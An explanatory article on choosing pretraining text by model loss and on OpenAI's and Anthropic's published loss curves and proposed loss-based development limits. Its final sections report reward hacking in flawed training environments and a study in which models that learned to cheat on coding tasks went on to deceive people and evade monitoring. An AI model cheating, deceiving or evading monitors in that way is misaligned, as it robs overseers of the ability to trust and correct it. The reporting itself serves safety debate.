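Thrush and colleagues first trained models with 160 million parameters and tested them on eight benchmarks. They compared their selection method with DSIR, an earlier method that favours documents whose word sequences are more typical of a target text than of the raw collection. They also compared it with the best selector from the *DataComp-LM* study, a hand-built classifier, combined with a manual language filter. They ranked the methods on each benchmark and averaged the ranks, so a method that came first on every benchmark would average 1.

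| Selection method | Average rank on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Hand-built classifier with manual language filtering | 1.375 |
| Perplexity correlations | 1.75 |
| DSIR | 4.5 |

Perplexity correlations beat DSIR on all eight benchmarks. Their ranks, summed over the eight, differ from the hand-built classifier's by three places, which is too little to call a difference. But average ranks don't show how far apart the scores are, and models this small score barely above chance on many tasks.

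The researchers then preregistered a larger set of runs, publishing the plan before they had results so that they could not report only the favourable ones. These runs used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and averaged scores over 22 benchmarks. On raw web text, the method's advantage over others grew with model size. On a pool that other filters had already cleaned, it gave no improvement. Perplexity filters have the same weakness, probably for the same reason.

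The losses can also predict how the public models themselves rank on a benchmark, but the predictions go wrong for models trained on unusual data. The main example is Microsoft's Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic, textbook-style text. Such a model may predict ordinary web pages badly, because it was never meant to imitate them, and still do well on exam questions. The single-index model can't adjust for this because it gives every language model the same weights on the losses from the 9,841 websites.

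### PreSelect: scoring single documents

A domain is a crude unit, since one site can hold both careful articles and comment spam. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, applied the same idea to individual documents, in a method they call PreSelect. It works as follows:

1. Take 300 pages from each of the 3,000 most common domains in the corpus, or 900,000 pages.
2. Measure the bits per character of six models on every page. The models are four sizes of Llama 1 and two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 to 65 billion parameters.
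3. Score each page by how well the models' order by loss matches their order by average score on 12 benchmarks.
4. Train a fastText classifier, a small program that judges a text by its words and word pairs, on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring pages and 200,000 of the lowest.
5. Run the classifier over the whole corpus and keep the top 10 percent.

The scoring in the second step took the equivalent of about 25 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, and the classifier needs only CPUs.

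With *N* models numbered from the lowest benchmark score to the highest, and $C_i$ standing for the bits per character of model *i* on the page, the page's score is

$$S = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\{C_i > C_j\}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the weaker model has the higher loss and 0 otherwise. Six models make 15 pairs, so a page with one pair out of order scores 14/15, or 0.93. Pages used as good examples had to score 1. If the six losses fell in random order, only one page in 720 would score 1, or about 1,250 of the 900,000. Roughly 200,000 did, so the agreement is not due to chance alone.

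#### The results

Shum and colleagues drew their text from RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages already filtered by rules to remove duplicates and much of the low-quality text. They trained models with one billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 300 billion. The table gives the average of eight test scores, along with bits per character on mathematics papers and on code (lower is better). The researchers used bits per character for mathematics and code because models this small solve almost no problems in either area.

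| Text | Average score | Mathematics papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28.1 | 1.023 | 0.901 |
| Thrush and colleagues, whole domains | 28.6 | 0.980 | 0.919 |
| Lowest perplexity | 29.1 | 0.957 | 0.853 |
| Thrush and colleagues, page classifier | 29.3 | 0.982 | 0.833 |
| Classifier for educational text | 31.1 | 0.906 | 0.816 |
| *DataComp-LM* classifier | 31.2 | 0.857 | 0.773 |
| PreSelect | 33.4 | 0.830 | 0.744 |
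| Entire pool, 300 billion tokens | 31.3 | 0.892 | 0.804 |

The model trained on PreSelect's 30 billion tokens beat one trained on all 300 billion, so the researchers say the method cuts computation tenfold. However, the model trained on the whole pool still did better on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage (27.6 against 23.5), and slightly better on ARC-Challenge. A developer also has to start with ten times as much text as the model will use.

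For models with 3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the average score was 34.7 with randomly chosen text, 37.8 with text chosen by the *DataComp-LM* classifier and 39.5 with text chosen by PreSelect. These averages cover only the tests in the main table. Over all 15 tests, PreSelect's lead over the classifier shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5 for the smaller model and from 1.7 to 0.8 for the larger one. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, both PreSelect models did worse than those trained on random pages.

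The researchers also tried C4 as the source, with a different architecture. Their one-billion-parameter model averaged 46.8 on eight tasks, compared with 44.7 for choosing text at random and 45.8 for the best competing method. They copied the competing methods' scores from another group's paper and tried to match its training settings, so small differences from those scores are weak evidence. About 40 percent of the total gain came from one test, ARC-Easy.

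#### Why domains did worse than documents

In these runs, the domain version of the earlier method did little better than random selection, which agrees with the preregistered result on filtered text. About 1,500 domains filled the budget, so the rule dropped all the others, including Wikipedia, whose correlation was only moderate. The Guardian's share of the text rose from 0.12 to 1.12 percent. HellaSwag accuracy fell from 40.0 to 36.3 percent. PreSelect raised Wikipedia's share from 0.36 to 3.12 percent and spread the rest of the text over many sites.

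Another reason, according to Shum and colleagues, is that using 90 models from different families adds noise. Base models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and a prompt that suits one family may handicap another, so some differences in benchmark scores don't reflect ability. In their early trials, for which they give no figures, pages chosen with models from mixed families did no better than random ones. Since PreSelect changed both the unit of selection and the set of models, the published comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

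### What the correlation picks up

Using six Llama models removes one source of noise but makes another problem worse. The 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 has the best benchmark score, followed by the 30-billion version. The two models with 13 billion parameters come next and the two with 7 billion come last, with Llama 2 ahead of Llama 1 at both sizes. In 13 of the 15 pairs the better model is the larger one, and in the other two it is the newer version of the same size. A page therefore gets a perfect score if larger models predict it better than smaller ones and Llama 2 predicts it better than Llama 1 at equal size. The 12 benchmarks add almost nothing to this ordering, which could have been worked out from the models' names.

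This may still be a sensible way to choose text. Large and small models predict boilerplate about equally well because both have learned it, and gibberish about equally badly because it is unpredictable. Pages that larger models consistently predict better contain something hard but learnable, so a new model might benefit from training on them. But this explanation doesn't involve benchmarks, as the method's name suggests it should. A useful control would rank the six models by number of parameters alone, choose pages by that ranking, and test whether the trained model did any worse.

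The age of the models' training data can also influence the scores. The words that most lower a page's score in PreSelect's classifier include "COVID-19", "coronavirus" and "2020". One possible reason is that Llama 2 trained on more recent text than Llama 1. If the small Llama 2 models predict pages about the pandemic better than the large Llama 1 models do, up to 5 of the 15 model pairs fall out of order, and the classifier learns to avoid the subject whether or not such pages are good training material.

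Model size is less dominant across 90 models from many developers, but it still has an effect. Suppose the invented example also included a sports site, on which P, Q and R had losses of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. The site's $\gamma$ would be 4, the same as the encyclopedia's, even if its true weight were zero and R predicted sports pages better only because it is bigger. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that losses on different domains are independent.

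Chance correlations are a smaller concern. If the 90 models were unrelated, a domain with no connection to the benchmark would show a rank correlation above 0.3 about once in 430 times, so about 23 of the 9,841 domains would be selected by chance. Many of the models belong to the same family or share training data, so the true number is higher.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, discuss the method as an example of observational research, which studies existing models instead of training new ones. They stress calendar time as a confounder, something that influences both quantities being compared. Newer models have better architectures, and developers have increasingly tuned their training data to resemble benchmark tasks. If newer models saw more mathematics forums and also more questions in the style of GSM8K, loss on the forums would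 track GSM8K scores even if the forums taught no arithmetic. No analysis of existing models can rule this out, because researchers can adjust for a confounder only after measuring it, and many developers do not publish their training data. König and colleagues also point out that the loss on a domain is a stand-in for what a developer controls, the domain's share of the training mixture.

Their framework helps explain the disagreement over how many models to use. Pooling many families gives more data points but averages over families that may respond differently to the same text. Using a single family avoids this but leaves only a handful of models, which differ mainly in size.

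### What a training run adds

Training new models answers part of the objection. Shum and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture, settings and number of tokens, changing only the text, so the selection caused the difference in scores, whatever had produced the correlations that guided it. Confounding can make the selection rule less effective, but it cannot create a gain in the final comparison.

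It is unclear from this run why the text helped. PreSelect's text contained almost nine times the usual share of Wikipedia, and the classifier favoured words typical of reference pages and programming sites. A developer could select much of the same material by hand. The comparison supports using the selected text, but it only weakly supports the hypothesis that text whose loss predicts ability is the text that improves it in training, because many other theories of what makes text good would lead to similar pages.

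A test with graded amounts of selection would be more informative, and Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, ran one for a simpler predictor. They found that a corpus tends to produce better scores on a multiple-choice benchmark when its word frequencies are closer to the benchmark's. Their measure is the cross-entropy between the two sets of frequencies, which ignores word order and needs no language model:

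$$H(Q, P) = -\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

where $Q(w)$ is the frequency of word *w* in the benchmark and $P(w)$ its frequency in the corpus. They then ranked the documents in an already filtered web corpus by how much each one raised or lowered this figure for seven tasks, kept the best 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on 70 billion tokens from each selection.

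Accuracy on the seven tasks rose with each step towards stricter selection, by about 14 points per bit of cross-entropy removed, and the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy across the steps was −0.997. Accuracy on four other tasks showed no trend. On a second corpus, made of educational pages, the gain was smaller and came mostly from discarding the worst fifth. Benchmark questions that had leaked into the training text explain little of these gains. On the first corpus, removing the documents that overlapped with the tests reduced a gain of 4.13 points to 3.40.

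The experiment is good evidence that a correlation between a property of text and benchmark scores can reflect a cause, because changing the property changed the scores by a matching amount. But scores improved mostly on the benchmarks that guided the selection, and Kim and colleagues call the improvement an upper bound that applies when the developer knows the target in advance. Any method that uses benchmark scores to choose text risks preparing a model for the test in the same way. PreSelect seems to have avoided this, perhaps because its ordering depends so little on the benchmarks. MMLU and HellaSwag were among the 12 tests used to produce the ordering, yet the one-billion-parameter model gained nothing on MMLU and lost a point on HellaSwag. Its largest gains were on other tests, such as ARC-Easy and a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

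In the same study, the average score over the seven tasks typically varied by 0.1 to 0.5 points across three runs that differed only in their random starting point. PreSelect's lead over the *DataComp-LM* classifier was well above that range at one billion parameters (1.5 points) but only a little above it at 3 billion (0.8 points).

The largest model in these tests of loss-based selection had 3 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the results hold for larger models. König and colleagues note that small experiments cannot show whether their results apply to larger models, and cite work in which conclusions about data selection stopped holding when other training settings changed. Kim and colleagues applied their word-frequency filter to a 30-billion-parameter model. In the second stage of its pretraining, a run on 200 billion tokens with filtered web text reached 74.3 percent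 on MMLU, compared with 75.6 percent for the usual mixture of 2 trillion tokens and 71.2 percent before the stage began. They did not train a third version on 200 billion unfiltered tokens, so it is unknown how much the filter contributed to that result.

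## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures compared with capability

Developers of the strongest AI models rarely publish their losses, so most of the evidence on loss and performance comes from small or older models. But OpenAI released the losses of 13 base models on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. At the time, both companies were discussing how to slow the development of the most advanced AI and whether a limit could be based on loss.

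### Loss on OpenAI's own code

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed sample of code from its internal codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. Private code is useful for this because copies are unlikely to be on the web. OpenAI staff had relied on this measure for some time. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI's model of that name, quotes them joking that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code).

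Pachocki argues that the other methods used to build modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If so, a base model's loss should be a good guide to what the finished system can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the levels he associates with particular models and abilities:

| Loss | Model or ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 |
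| About 0.91 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative" abilities, which he expects but has not yet seen |

If these figures are in nats, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the mathematics model, and the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the tokens that occurred rose from 37 to 47 percent.

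The last row is a forecast, and there is little evidence for it. OpenAI's training after pretraining changed between GPT-4 and the mathematics model, so the lower loss may explain only part of the new ability. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues also could see the thresholds in their experiments, such as the one for exam questions, only after models had crossed them.

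Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can make answers much better without lowering perplexity. OpenAI also admits that the sample of held-out code is small.

The figures came with a proposal that AI developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Publishing the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but Pachocki considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify this.

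### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's loss changed little for almost three years. As Mowshowitz reads the graph, GPT-5.2 was only slightly better than GPT-4, and the one clear improvement in between was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put numbers on this change for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They plotted the 13 losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. With time $t$ in years, a breakpoint $t_b$ in February 2026 and a loss of $L_b$ at that point, the fit is

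$$L(t) = \begin{cases} L_b + 0.022\,(t_b - t) & \text{before the break} \\ L_b - 0.156\,(t - t_b) & \text{after it} \end{cases}$$

Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model that appears on the graph and has a lower loss than the released models.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR gives a range of four to ten depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The old rate is so low that small changes to it greatly change the ratio. If the loss had been falling by 0.03 a year before the break, the factor would be about five.

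The interpretation of the break matters for Pachocki's forecast because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

#### Delayed gains

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that the jump fits what was already public. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. Outside estimates were that a very large training run takes three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 gave the company time to fix its problems, apply its accumulated research and use computing power it had not been able to use well before.

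The commenter calls this the leading hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out, but does not claim to be certain. The evidence is circumstantial, consisting mainly of timing and one executive's description.

If the catch-up explanation is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than the recent slope. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of 0.91. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from late 2026, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average, nearly twice the old rate but about a quarter of the new one. The catch-up would also end once the company had used up its backlog of ideas and computing power.

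#### Problems of measurement

The break could also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, and GPT-4o switched to o200k, which alone could shift the loss.

If o200k needs 2 percent fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, for example, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.93 instead of 0.91. That difference is about a year's progress at the old rate. Putting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the new scale would raise their losses, so the early decline would be steeper and the break in 2026 less sharp.

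This correction would not remove the 2026 fall, though, because the tokenizer changed in 2024. The tokenizer could explain that fall only if OpenAI had changed it again in early 2026 without adjusting the figures.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the whole graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since the sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem for comparing models than for judging one model, because all 13 were tested on the same code and an unusually difficult file raises every loss. It is more of a problem if the code is unrepresentative, because a model trained on much more code in the same programming languages could improve sharply on this sample without improving as much on other text.

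### Capability indices that did not bend

If the fall in loss made OpenAI's models much more capable, other measures of capability should also have risen faster in 2026. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. The index combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the method has to link them through the tests they share. It uses item response theory, which is also used to score exams for people. In the simplest form of the theory, a model with ability $\theta$ has the following probability of solving a task of difficulty $b$:

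$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Suppose models A and B score 73 and 50 percent on one test. The formula puts A one unit above B. On a second test, B scores 73 percent and model C scores 50, so B is one unit above C. This puts A two units above C, even though they never took the same test. The full method fits the abilities of all models and the difficulties of all tests together. It makes no assumption about how capability depends on computing power, and it does not use loss, so it is a separate check on the trend that Pachocki published.

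METR uses a similar measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI), alongside the tests of public models in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Neither index shows a break in early 2026 like the one in the loss.

The acceleration in loss has not appeared in the capability indices, and the reverse happened two years earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

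#### METR's explanation

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, offered an explanation on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models differ in how well they predict a single token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. A model that can write a long solution, check it and correct its mistakes may do much better on benchmarks than another model with the same loss. Both indices let models use as many output tokens as they need, so improving either ability can raise a model's score.

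This could hide a break, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 2025 better prediction adds 2 points to an index and better use of tokens adds 12. In 2026, prediction adds 10 points and use of tokens adds 4. The index rises by 14 points in both years, although prediction contributes five times as much in the second.

The weakness of this account is that one source of progress must have slowed at about the time the other sped up. That might not be a coincidence, since a company with a fixed amount of computing power could cause both changes by moving some of it from reinforcement learning to pretraining. The researchers present the idea as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

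One result from Epoch AI fits the hypothesis. Epoch AI examined four measures for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models. Three showed it, but an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2 did not. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so models gain less from long, repeated work. Epoch AI itself suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so it is hard to credit the speed-up to any one of them.

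A more direct test would be to give every OpenAI model the same short output limit. If METR's explanation is right, scores under that limit should show a break in 2026, because loss would account for more of the difference between models.

A real acceleration may also not show up in the indices. The full title of METR's report on its capability tests includes the warning that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". When the strongest models solve nearly all the tasks in a test, further improvement barely raises their scores. There are also fewer than ten months of results since the break, which makes a modest change of slope difficult to detect.

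### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded to OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's pretraining loss. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models and includes Mythos Preview. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

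Differences between tokenizers can also change the slopes of loss curves. Suppose two companies have equally good models and measure loss on the same code, but the second company's tokenizer produces 1.5 times as many tokens. When the first company's loss per token falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the second's falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The first drops by 0.15 and the second by only 0.10, although the models improved equally. Both losses fell by a sixth, and any bend in the curves would come at the same date, so proportional change and timing are safer to compare than points lost per year. Comparison is harder still when the companies use different code, since some codebases leave more room for improvement than others.

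METR updated its analysis after Anthropic's release. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. That fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up, because a company that had not stalled would have less to recover. It is also consistent with a smaller acceleration at both companies.

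Capability at the two companies also sped up at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist notes that the industry's 2024 speed-up on the ECI came from OpenAI. The slope for OpenAI's best models roughly doubled that year, while Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later change to AI agents that help with AI development, but nostalgebraist suggests it may instead be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. If so, neither company's speed-up in capability coincided with its fastest fall in loss, though the data for single companies are sparse.

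### Capability gained after pretraining

Kaplan's main evidence against relying on loss is a set of models with nearly equal losses but very different capability scores. The table gives his figures as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The last column is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
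| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by only 0.002 while the capability score rose by 22 points. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so the gain must have come almost entirely after pretraining. The three Claude models differ by 10 points in capability with no comparable change in loss.

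GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3 and 5.5 below o1. GPT-4o and o1 have equal losses. In three of the other five pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The Pearson correlation between loss and score is 0.08.

These figures come from a handful of models that Kaplan chose to make a point, so they cannot establish how often loss is misleading. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher, and both models are from before OpenAI applied its reasoning training to its main models. In these figures, loss was a reliable guide to capability only between models with similar later training. The studies of fine-tuning found the same problem in small models.

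AECI has limitations as a measure of capability. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's program and added its own benchmarks. AECI covers about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two sets of results overlap little, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on Epoch AI's public index, ECI. Still, ECI ranks the same reasoning models in the same order, with o1 at about 142.7 and o3 at about 147.1, a gap of 4.4 points compared with 6.5 on AECI.

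Pachocki's claim that other methods harness the intelligence of the base model could still be true. Reinforcement learning may have taught o3 to use abilities that GPT-4o's base model already had in some form, and the figures do not rule that out because they measure only what the finished models can do. But someone who wants to limit dangerous abilities needs to know what people can get a system to do, and GPT-4o and o3 differ greatly in that respect.

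### Loss as a basis for limits

Part of the argument for basing limits on loss is that the alternatives are weak. Governments and companies have often considered limits on computing power, but developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less of it. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers perplexity much better than compute for this reason. A limit set at a loss of 0.75 would still apply to a company that reached that loss with a tenth of the usual computation.

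A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and so before the most capable version of the model exists. Loss can still measure improvement after models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to base limits on in many possible schemes for pacing development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the proposal to the White House Accords, in which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards.

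Kaplan says he is eager to work on shared measures, but he names three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss and thinks a complete scheme would have to address them.

First, loss does not capture capability gains from reinforcement learning. Suppose developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 without better monitoring. GPT-4.5, at 0.876, would have broken the limit, while o3, at 0.902, would have been within it despite its higher capability score.

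The second drawback is that developers could manipulate the loss figure. Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit they would benefit from a higher loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Kaplan's argument that changes to training could raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Changing the format of the evaluation could have the same effect.

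When Ankner and colleagues filtered their training text, the resulting one-billion-parameter model did better on later tasks, even though its loss on the original mixture was about 0.08 nats higher. The losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code also differ by 0.08, but the two measurements use different text, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. A developer could also raise a model's loss by changing the test temperature, although an outside evaluator could detect this by trying several temperatures.

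An outside body could reduce the room for manipulation by running every company's base model on a private text and reporting bits per byte. This would also let readers compare loss levels between companies, which the present curves do not allow. It would not solve the problem of deliberate changes to the training data, because those changes would actually raise the model's loss.

The third drawback Kaplan describes is that companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covers only pretraining. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning that a model's behaviour departs from what people intended. A badly designed training environment can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

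A Chinese commentator, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, connects this argument to a study Anthropic published in November 2025. Models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations unlike their training. The study supports the claim that reinforcement learning can be dangerous, but it does not show that a loss limit would increase the total risk, because the limit would also hold back the base models from which reinforcement learning starts.

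All three objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal already refers to "other measurements", so the disagreement is partly about which measurements to add and how much weight to give them. Kaplan proposes tracking three things as well as loss:

- the overall capability of the model after all its training;
- its ability to evade monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up AI research.

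He particularly wants to avoid AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Loss is at best an indirect measure of how close a company is to that point. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed publishing the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators inside the company check such figures.

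Kaplan also thinks the measures could support a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That rule would need a definition of "much stronger". A capability index would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3, but neither index showed a change in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026. Using loss and a capability index together would cover both cases, although a model could still gain a dangerous ability that barely changes either number.
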